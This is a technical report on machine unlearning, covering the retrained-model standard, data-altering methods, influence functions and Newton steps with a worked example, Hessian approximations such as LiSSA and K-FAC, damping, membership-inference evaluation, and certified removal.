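# Machine unlearning by altering training data and by influence functions

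## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang named the process in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). Removing an example from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training spreads the example's effect over a very large set of numbers, none of which depends on that example alone.

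One family of unlearning methods alters training examples or adds artificial ones so that the model stops relying on the unwanted material. Another uses influence functions, which are formulas that estimate how a model's parameters would change if a training example were given slightly less weight. Both are meant to take far less computation than retraining. Influence-function methods depend on the accuracy of their estimates, which researchers dispute for large neural networks.

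### What training does with an example

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameter values. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers. For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall as each parameter changes, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many passes through the data.

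Fine-tuning is the same training procedure, but it starts from the parameters of a model that already works and usually takes less data and fewer steps. Much of practical unlearning is fine-tuning with unusual data or an unusual loss. The crudest version, gradient ascent, reverses each training step so that the loss on the unwanted examples goes up.

Subtracting the training steps that an example caused does not fully remove its influence from a model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Machine Unlearning*. Batches come in random order, and every update depends on all the updates before it. An example used early in training therefore affects every later step, including steps on quite different examples, and those effects remain after its own steps are subtracted.

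### The retrained model as the reference

The forget set contains the examples to be removed, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. Researchers judge unlearning against the retrained model, which is trained from the start on the retain set alone.

Strictly, the standard is a whole distribution of models, since two training runs with different random seeds end in different parameters even on identical data. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, give the usual formal version. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of models that the unlearning method produces and $\nu$ the distribution that retraining produces. The method succeeds to within $(\epsilon, \delta)$ if, for every measurable set $B$ of possible models,

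$$\mu(B) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\nu(B) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(B) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\mu(B) + \delta.$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Zhao and colleagues write that the only known exact methods for neural networks retrain either the whole model or part of a collection of models. All other unlearning is approximate. A few approximate methods have a proof that bounds $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ (certified removal), but for most of them nobody knows the values, so researchers have to judge success by experiment.

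Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on the same data can produce different parameters, and that training on different data can produce the same ones. Under this definition, therefore, inspecting one model's weights cannot show whether an example's influence is gone.

### Who wants data removed, and what kind

The most discussed motive for removing data from a model is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy act let people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a model may have memorised some of it. Security is another motive, and it is not a new one. Cao and Yang considered attackers who add crafted samples to the training data of a malware detector, and reported that removing a single polluted sample from one such detector, Zozzle, took over a day of retraining. They also described a member of their laboratory who lent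 out a laptop. The borrower searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and the owner's phone kept recommending news about it after the search record was gone.

How thoroughly data must be removed depends on which of these motives applies. Someone repairing a poisoned filter only needs the filter to work again, but a person who withdraws consent wants no trace of their data left, even a harmless one. Bourtoule and colleagues leave poisoning out of their study because their guarantee is far stricter than such a repair needs.

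Unlearning requests differ in the shape of the forget set as well as in motive. Instance unlearning removes scattered individual examples, such as one user's photographs. Class unlearning removes every example of one category, such as all the automobiles in a labelled image collection. Language models have led to a further type of request, to remove a topic or an ability, which fits the definition poorly. Xu, Du and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) that a fact or capability may derive from records that nobody can identify. In that case there is no forget set in the strict sense, and no retrained model to compare with. A developer can assemble texts on the topic, but may omit records that contributed. A model that only refuses to answer may still contain the information.

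### Where "data-driven unlearning" comes from

The practice of treating altered data and influence functions together comes from surveys of the field. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods into those that work with many kinds of model, those built for one kind, and "data-driven" ones, which include data partitioning, data augmentation and data influence. The best-known partitioning method is SISA, in which Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into separate shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held it, starting from a checkpoint saved before that example entered training. The rest of this report covers augmentation and influence.

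Data augmentation usually means enlarging a training set with variants of its own examples. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies it in roughly that sense, as an aid to other unlearning methods. Nguyen and colleagues use the term for noise designed to manipulate the model's error. Error-maximising noise consists of artificial inputs that give the model a high loss on a chosen label, and training on them damages what the model has learned about that class. Error-minimising noise does nearly the opposite by making an example so easy that the model learns little from it. It must be added before training begins, so it cannot remove what a model has already learned.

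The term "influence" is used even more loosely. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (Xu, 2024) keeps the three-part scheme but groups influence with poisoning, and gives the example of feeding the model wrong samples of a class it should forget. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) puts influence-based updates among the methods that modify the model. This is reasonable, because an influence function starts from the data but is usually applied by editing the parameters directly. Both data alteration and influence functions depend on how a change in the data affects the parameters. Methods that alter data make the change and let further training update the parameters, while influence functions try to calculate the result.

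### Why lower accuracy is not the goal

Low accuracy on the forget set is not a reliable measure of forgetting, because a model that never trained on that data may still classify most of it correctly. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) defines forget accuracy as something to minimise, ideally to the level of a model that never trained on the data, and explains that level as random guessing or the model's baseline performance on unseen data. On a ten-category image task, random guessing can be 10% accurate and the baseline 94%.

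For examples removed at random, the second figure is the right one. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* Suppose that the training examples are independent draws from some population, and that the ones to delete are chosen at random. The retrained model depends only on the examples that stayed, so the deleted examples are fresh draws from the population relative to that model, just like test examples. Its expected loss and accuracy on them therefore equal its expected loss and accuracy on the population. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) adds a version for single forget sets, showing that a sizeable gap between accuracy on the forget set and accuracy on the test set is improbable when both sets are large. Both results assume random selection. People who ask for deletion may well differ from people who do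 not, in which case the two accuracies could differ too.

The experiment by Wu and colleagues is consistent with the proof. It used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a common network, ResNet-18. Retrained models classified 94.75% of the forgotten images correctly, against 94.35% of the test images. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to 20.02%, but only by ruining the classifier, whose accuracy on the test images fell to 20.39%.

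A better score rewards agreement with the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues take the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and the test set, subtract each gap from one, and multiply the results, so a perfect match scores 1. On the CIFAR-10 averages just quoted, gradient ascent would score about 0.01, but plain fine-tuning on the retain set would score about 0.94, even though it left accuracy on the forgotten images at 99.74%. Damaging the model lowers the score sharply, but failing to forget barely lowers it, because even a perfect deletion would reduce accuracy on the forget set by only about five percentage points. A network of this kind classifies nearly every image in its training set correctly, and about 95% of other images.

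Does random deletion leave anything to remove, then? *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) takes the view that it does not, since randomly chosen examples add no meaningful information to what the remaining ones supply. That is roughly true on average and false for particular examples. Zhao and colleagues use a memorisation score, which for example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ is

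$$\Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where the probabilities range over repeated training runs. A typical picture of a cat scores near zero, because a model recognises it either way. A cat labelled "dog" can score near one: only a model trained on that very picture will answer "dog". For the mislabelled picture a retrained model should get the recorded label wrong, so a fall in forget accuracy is correct there. In their experiments most unlearning algorithms did worse as the forget set became more memorised. All of them did worse when the forget and retain sets lay close together in the network's internal representation, where erasing one tends to damage the other.

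When unlearning removes a whole class rather than random examples, accuracy on that class should be zero, because a model never trained on automobiles has no reason to answer "automobile". *Representation Unlearning* (2026) accordingly reports forget accuracy for class removal and calls it inapplicable to random removal. But zero accuracy is not enough to show that a model behaves like one retrained without the class. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that a model retrained without automobiles tends to call them trucks. If an unlearned model rarely makes this mistake, an observer can tell that the class was removed. To measure this, they trained a simple classifier to separate trucks from other images using the network's raw score for "truck", then counted how many automobiles it classified as trucks. The share was 90% for retrained models,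 17% after gradient ascent, and under 7% after a stronger method, saliency unlearning.

### Asking whether an example was in the training data

Their test is a variant of the membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. The attack works because models tend to be more confident, with a lower loss, on examples they trained on. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe the original form, in which the attacker queries shadow models, stand-ins for the target, and trains a second classifier on their confidence scores to separate training examples from other examples. To test unlearning, the attacker tries to tell whether a model trained on an example and then unlearned it, or never trained on it at all. The method passes if the attacker cannot tell. This test can detect a difference that accuracy misses,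 since a model may give the same correct label with 99.9% confidence before deletion and 80% after retraining.

Passing an attack-based test is only as convincing as the attack is strong, and attacks tuned to each example find leaks that simpler ones miss. The retrained model is also the reference for attack scores, and Wu and colleagues warn that a lower score is no improvement if retraining itself gives a higher one. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that information about the forget set can still be recovered from a network's internal representation even when its outputs suggest successful forgetting.

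Evidence on both families of methods comes in several kinds. Proofs give guarantees, but only for simple models. Researchers can retrain small networks without a given example and compare the actual effect with the influence estimate. Fully retraining a large language model usually takes too much compute, so tests on these models rely on substitutes that need less. Unlearning experiments compare the model a method produces with a retrained one, while attacks and audits test the unlearned model for traces of the removed data.

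## How deleting or changing data shifts a model's parameters

An influence function is a derivative that measures how fast a model's best-fitting parameters change as the weight of one training example changes. A derivative describes infinitesimal changes, and deleting an example is a larger change, so the formula is approximate even for simple models. It is less reliable for neural networks, because their training does not meet the formula's assumptions.

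### The derivation

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the standard derivation. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples and $\ell(z, \theta)$ the loss on example $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

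At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla L(\hat\theta) = 0$. The individual examples still have non-zero gradients there, but these cancel.

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the quantity to minimise becomes $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)$. (This $\epsilon$ is a weight and has nothing to do with the $\epsilon$ in the formal definition of unlearning.) The new minimiser $\theta_\epsilon$ must also have zero gradient:

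$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, $\theta_\epsilon$ lies close to $\hat\theta$. Write $\Delta$ for the difference. Over a short distance the gradient changes almost linearly, at a rate given by the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 L(\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The condition becomes

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell(z, \hat\theta)\,\Delta \approx 0.$$

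The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. The last is a product of two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. Solving for $\Delta$, dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ shrink to zero gives the influence function:

$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

In the average loss every example has weight $1/n$, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The predicted shift in the parameters is therefore

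$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

To predict the effect on some other example, such as a test image, multiply by that example's gradient:

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

A positive number means that deleting $z$ would raise the test loss, so $z$ was helping.

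The gradient of the deleted example measures how strongly it pulled on the parameters. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and little influence, while a surprising one has much more. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much moving the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the data. The same gradient therefore produces a small shift where the average loss curves steeply and a much larger one where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang demonstrate the error of omitting this factor using logistic regression (a linear classifier) to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training 7 appears helpful for recognising a test 7 when influence is measured by the product of gradients alone, although many were in fact harmful.

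### From robust statistics to machine learning

The formula is much older than deep learning. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) find a precursor in von Mises's work from the 1940s. Jaeckel described the same approximation in an unpublished Bell Telephone Laboratories memorandum in 1972 and called it the "infinitesimal jackknife". Hampel's 1974 paper on the "influence curve" made it central to robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad observations can move an estimate. From 1977, Cook and others used influence to find the data points that most affected a regression. Their problems were small by present standards, such as one from 1980, mentioned by Koh and Liang, with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

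Koh and Liang's contribution was largely computational. They showed how to evaluate the formula with tools already available in machine-learning software, and applied it to image classifiers and spam filters. Most later work on influence in neural networks, including the unlearning methods, builds on their version.

### Deleting a group

Unlearning requests often cover many examples. Let $\rho$ be the share of the training data in the forget set, and let $L_F$ and $L_R$ be the average losses on the forget set and the retain set. At the original optimum the two gradients balance:

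$$(1-\rho)\,\nabla L_R(\hat\theta) + \rho\,\nabla L_F(\hat\theta) = 0.$$

The retrained parameters $\hat\theta + d$ make the retain-set gradient zero. Expanding that gradient around $\hat\theta$ as before gives $\nabla L_R(\hat\theta) + H_R\,d \approx 0$, where $H_R$ is the Hessian on the retained data. Substituting from the balance condition,

$$d \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\hat\theta).$$

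Wu and colleagues prove that the error is of order $\|d\|^2$ if the loss is smooth, $H_R$ is invertible and the retrained parameters lie in the same valley of the loss as the original ones. They also note that the shift follows the positive gradient of the forget-set loss, so it increases that loss, as gradient ascent does. Unlike in plain gradient ascent, the inverse Hessian adjusts the direction of the shift and sets its length.

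This group formula is a Newton step. It replaces the retain-set loss with the quadratic that matches its slope and curvature at $\hat\theta$, then moves to that quadratic's lowest point. Adding up the single-example influence estimates gives something slightly different, $\rho\,H^{-1}\nabla L_F(\hat\theta)$, with the Hessian on all the data. Since $H$ is the weighted average of $H_R$ and the forget-set Hessian $H_F$, the Newton step can also be written as

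$$d \approx \rho\,(H - \rho H_F)^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\hat\theta).$$

The Newton-step estimate differs from the influence-function estimate only in that it removes the deleted examples' curvature from the Hessian.

### A worked example

For example, fitting a one-parameter model to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ gives their mean, $\theta = 4$. The gradient for a number $x$ is $\theta - x$, and every second derivative is 1, so the Hessians $H$ and $H_R$ both equal 1.

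The gradient for the data point 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The influence formula predicts that deleting this point shifts $\theta$ by $\tfrac14 \times (-6) = -1.5$, to 2.5. For the Newton step, $\rho = \tfrac14$ and $\rho/(1-\rho) = \tfrac13$, so the shift is $\tfrac13 \times (-6) = -2$ and $\theta$ becomes 2, which is the mean of the remaining points 1, 2 and 3.

Deleting 3 as well makes the average gradient of the two deleted numbers $(1 - 6)/2 = -2.5$ and gives $\rho = \tfrac12$. The influence estimate then shifts the parameter by $-1.25$, and the Newton step shifts it by $-2.5$.

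| Numbers deleted | Influence estimate | Newton step | True mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 10 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For a mean, the influence estimate is $1-\rho$ times the true shift, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the data deleted. The estimate falls short by a quarter after deleting a quarter of the data and by half after deleting half, but by only 0.1% after deleting one number in a thousand. The Newton step is exact because the loss is quadratic, and Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that this holds for any quadratic loss.

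In the second row, the influence formula gets the direction of 3's effect wrong, which is a worse error than the shortfall. With all four numbers present, 3 is below the mean, so the formula estimates that removing it raises the mean by 0.25. But once 10 is gone, the mean is 2, and removing 3 lowers it. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, each evaluated at the old parameters, so it does not account for how one deletion changes the effect of another.

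### Large deletions in real data

Similar shortfalls appear in real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related examples, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They then compared the predicted effect of deleting each group with the actual effect, measured by retraining without the group. The predicted ranking of the groups closely matched the actual ranking, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But the predictions generally understated the effect, often by a lot, while a Newton step came close to the actual effect on most of the datasets.

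Data attribution is mostly used to find which training examples mattered most, so it only needs estimates that rank the examples well. Unlearning needs an accurate estimate of the parameter shift itself, because a shift in the right direction but half the right size leaves half the influence in place.

How far an influence estimate falls short depends on which examples are deleted, as well as how many. Koh and colleagues show that when copies of a single example are deleted from a linear classifier's training data, the Newton estimate of the change in a prediction equals the influence estimate divided by $1 - s$, where $s$ is roughly the share of the curvature in that example's direction that came from the copies. In the worked example, $s$ is $\tfrac14$ for the number 10, so the influence estimate of 1.5 corresponds to a Newton estimate of $1.5 / 0.75 = 2$. A common kind of example has an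 $s$ near zero. For an unusual example, with features that hardly any other example shares, $s$ can be close to 1 even in a very large dataset, and deleting that one example then leads to a severe underestimate. The good rankings are not guaranteed either, since Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data in which the influence and Newton estimates have opposite signs.

Unusual directions become more common as the number of parameters grows. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that influence estimates lose accuracy when a model has about as many parameters as examples, and lose more when it has far more parameters, as modern networks usually do. The Newton step is more accurate in these cases but takes more computation, because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each forget set, while the influence formula uses the same one for every deletion. *Certified Data Removal Under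 High-dimensional Settings* (2025) argues that in high dimensions a single Newton step leaves too large an error for certified removal, and compares it with two steps.

### Editing an example instead of deleting it

Often only part of a training example is unwanted. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) describes a celebrity's leaked home address copied into thousands of social media posts. Deleting the posts would throw away a lot of harmless text. It makes more sense to work out what the model would have learned from the same posts with the address blanked out.

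The derivation hardly changes. Let $\tilde z$ be the corrected version of $z$. Add weight $\epsilon$ to $\tilde z$ and take the same weight away from $z$, then set $\epsilon = 1/n$ to complete the swap. The predicted shift is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla \ell(\tilde z, \hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)\big),$$

and for several edited examples the gradient differences add up. The correction can alter the input, the label or both. It need not be small in itself, since only the weights move gradually from one version to the other. Koh and Liang note that this makes the formula usable for text, where an edit cannot be made arbitrarily small. Warnecke and colleagues also use it to remove an entire feature, such as a person's name in a spam filter. They set the feature to zero wherever it occurs, apply the update and then cut the input out of the model. For models that multiply their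 inputs by weights, they prove that training with the feature at zero is equivalent to training without it.

A version that needs less computation replaces $H^{-1}$ with a small constant $\tau$. The update then combines a gradient descent step on the corrected examples with a gradient ascent step on the originals. It works for any differentiable loss, but requires tuning $\tau$ by measuring how well the model has forgotten the data.

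In the worked example, suppose that 10 was a typing error for 4. At $\theta = 4$ the new gradient is 0 and the old one is $-6$, so the predicted shift is $-\tfrac14 \times 6 = -1.5$ and the new parameter is 2.5, which is exactly the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The influence formula also gave 2.5 for deleting 10, because setting the new gradient to zero turns the editing formula into the deletion formula. To first order, replacing an example with one whose gradient is zero at the current parameters has the same effect as deleting it, and this links altering data mathematically to influence functions. Some methods use the formula in reverse to find a change to the inputs that would imitate a deletion.

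### Computing the shift without the full Hessian

The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters is a $p \times p$ matrix, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Warnecke and colleagues could store and invert it for a linear model with about 2,000 parameters, and then handle an unlearning request in less than a second. For a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, the Hessian would have a trillion entries and take up about four terabytes at four bytes per entry.

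The formulas, however, use $H^{-1}$ only in a product with one vector $v$, such as the gradient of the deleted example. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Standard software can compute it for one example in about the time an ordinary gradient takes, without constructing $H$. The remaining problem is to compute $H^{-1}v$ from products with $H$.

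**Conjugate gradients** is a classical way to compute $H^{-1}v$. This is the vector $t$ that minimises $\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$, since the gradient $Ht - v$ is zero there. The algorithm searches for that minimum, multiplying $H$ by one vector per step. An exact answer takes $p$ steps, but far fewer often give a good approximation. The drawback is that each step requires a pass through the whole training set.

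**LiSSA** avoids this by working with samples. The name stands for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, and *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) introduced it as a way of training models. It starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - \tilde H)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde H$ is the Hessian on one randomly chosen example or a small batch. With a single parameter, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer $1/0.5 = 2$. The method requires scaling the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1, and it averages several runs to reduce noise. Koh and Liang obtained accurate results on a digit classifier with ten runs of 5,000 steps each, which together drew fewer samples than the 55,000 training images.

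LiSSA converges slowly in directions with little curvature. In a direction with curvature 0.001, its estimate is still 37% short after a thousand steps. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues note that LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. For large language models, they replaced these steps with a simplified model of the curvature.

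**K-FAC**, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, is the simplification they built on. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, devised it to speed up training. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, describes the resulting matrices as cheap to store and to compute with. The saving comes from the structure of a layer. Consider one that turns $M$ input numbers into $P$ output numbers through a table of $MP$ weights. For a single example, the gradient with respect to those weights is the product of two short vectors: the layer's input $a$, and the gradient $s$ with respect to its output. K-FAC makes two assumptions. It treats different layers as unrelated, so that each has its own block of curvature, and it treats $a$ and $s$ as statistically independent. The block for a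 layer then becomes a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of another:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top].$$

The product can be inverted by inverting $A$ and $S$ separately. If $V$ is the part of $v$ that belongs to this layer, arranged as a table, the answer is $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$. The two inverses are computed once and reused for every later query. With $M$ and $P$ both equal to 1,000, the full block would have a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each.

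K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ instead of the Hessian. $G$ is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs depended linearly on its parameters near the current point. For the usual losses, this curvature is never negative in any direction.

**EK-FAC** refines K-FAC's estimate of the curvature. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and it stretches or shrinks vectors along each one by a fixed factor. In K-FAC, the factor for each direction must be the product of one number from $A$ and one from $S$. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them from data, which requires storing only one number per weight. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influences in models of up to 52 billion parameters, although only for the multilayer perceptron layers. They found it about as accurate as LiSSA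 and orders of magnitude faster, judging accuracy by agreement with a substitute for retraining, described below. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's refinement in their language-model experiments and used plain K-FAC.

### Damping

All these methods produce enormous shifts in directions where the curvature is close to zero, because they divide by the curvature. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, giving $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ or $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$. This raises the curvature by $\lambda$ in every direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the shift along a direction of curvature 1 shrinks by about 1%, and along a direction of curvature 0.0001 it shrinks by 99%. Damping also makes LiSSA converge faster, because no direction is flat any more.

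Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping has the same effect as adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls the parameters back towards their old values. In the worked example, $\lambda = 1$ would halve the influence estimate and leave $\theta$ at 3.25 after the deletion of 10, where the true answer is 2. Retraining has no such penalty, so Wu and colleagues call the damped formula a surrogate for the true displacement. As $\lambda$ grows, the Hessian has less effect on the update, which becomes gradient ascent with a small step when $\lambda$ is very large.

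*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) applies a damped update of this kind to language models, using K-FAC, but justifies it differently. Among all parameter changes that alter the model's outputs on the retained data by a fixed small amount, a change in the Gauss-Newton direction raises the loss on the forget set most. This argument does not require the update to imitate retraining. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues also derive the link to retraining for linear models, but say that it carries no guarantee for neural networks.

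### What the derivation assumes, and what deep networks break

The derivation assumed that the gradient at $\hat\theta$ is zero, which holds only if training has converged. Developers usually stop training a neural network earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting, so some gradient $g$ remains. Koh and Liang show that a Newton step from such a point combines the influence term with $-H^{-1}g$, which is further training and does not depend on the chosen example. A comparison with retraining that runs for longer than the original training would mix the two. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of the extra training as a nuisance rather than a failure of the influence estimate.

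The loss must also curve upwards in every direction, so that $H$ has an inverse and the minimum is unique. Networks with more parameters than training examples generally violate this requirement. They have many equally good minima joined by flat directions, and if training stopped early, some directions may curve downwards, which would reverse the sign of the predicted shift. Replacing $H$ with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix ensures positive curvature and an inverse, but it does not make the network's minimum unique. A network retrained from random parameters may settle in a different minimum from the original, while an influence update always stays near the old one.

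The formula also assumes that second derivatives exist and carry useful information. Many networks contain functions made of two straight pieces that meet at a sharp corner. Koh and Liang tested a linear classifier whose loss has such a corner and found that the formula greatly overestimated the effect of deleting examples. When they computed the influences with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95.

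Finally, the change has to be small, which depends on the request as much as on the model. A single example out of millions usually carries little weight, but deleting or changing it may still have a large effect. For instance, a mislabelled picture that a network has memorised is likely to be unusual, with little other data constraining the parameters in the direction it shifts them.

Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Two are errors in the ordinary sense: the linear approximation, and the inexact product with the inverse. The other three come from the starting point of retraining, the pull that damping adds, and incomplete training. In their experiments on neural networks these three accounted for most of the gap, so a better solver would not close it. They conclude that the damped formula accurately estimates something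 other than retraining, which they name the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped, it is

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from its old output. The derivative of this function at $\epsilon = 0$ is exactly $-(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z, \theta^s)$, with no need for convergence or a unique minimum. This is the substitute against which Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC. It describes a model that changes its treatment of one example while staying close to its old outputs and old parameters. For finding influential or mislabelled examples that may be all a developer needs. Unlearning has a stricter reference, the retrained model, and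 nothing ties that model to the old parameters.

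## Proofs that cover simple models

Researchers can prove unlearning with an inexact influence estimate if they can bound the estimate's error and add enough random noise to the model to hide an error of that size. They can do both for linear models with well-behaved losses. For deep networks they usually cannot bound the error, and most recent guarantees for these networks rely on noise alone, without influence functions.

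### A guarantee borrowed from differential privacy

The inequalities that define $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearning come from differential privacy. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one example barely changes the distribution of trained models. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or vice versa. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether the model was ever trained on a record can then reach at most 73% confidence. A small positive $\delta$ allows rare outcomes that break this limit.

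Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, place their method between two extremes. Retraining meets the standard perfectly but takes the most computation. Differentially private training meets it with no work at deletion time, because the model never depended much on any one example, but it usually makes the model much less accurate. Its guarantee also weakens as requests accumulate, from $\epsilon$ for one example to $k\epsilon$ for $k$ examples. Unlearning can be easy even without differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and copies the label of the closest one, so deleting an example removes its influence completely.

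The guarantee also depends on the choice of reference model. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the output of their training algorithm on the remaining data. Much later work compares it with a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure, including any noise. A procedure that overwrites every model with random numbers passes this second comparison perfectly. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, note that a certificate of indistinguishability does not guarantee a useful model.

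Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that the standard is too strict because it guards against an unrealistically strong attacker, who may know all the remaining data. They propose protecting only against someone who obtains what the system has stored, so less information needs protecting when the system stores less.

### Certified removal, step by step

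A model's parameters can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data, so closeness alone does not guarantee removal. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example has an input feature that no other example uses. The weight on that feature is zero unless the example was in the training data. An update that shrinks the weight from 0.5 to 0.001 nearly matches retraining, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the example was there.

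Their remedy starts before any deletion request arrives. The operator draws a random vector $b$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, and trains a linear model to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i, \theta) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + b^\top\theta.$$

The middle term is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. When the loss is convex (it never curves downwards), this penalty ensures a single minimum. The last term tilts the loss in a random direction.

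When a request comes, the operator takes the Newton step described earlier. If the step landed exactly on the new minimum, the gradient on the retained data would be zero there. Usually it misses slightly and leaves a small gradient $u$. With $n_R$ retained examples and $\tilde\theta$ for the updated parameters,

$$\sum_{i \in R} \nabla\ell(z_i, \tilde\theta) + \lambda n_R\tilde\theta + b = u.$$

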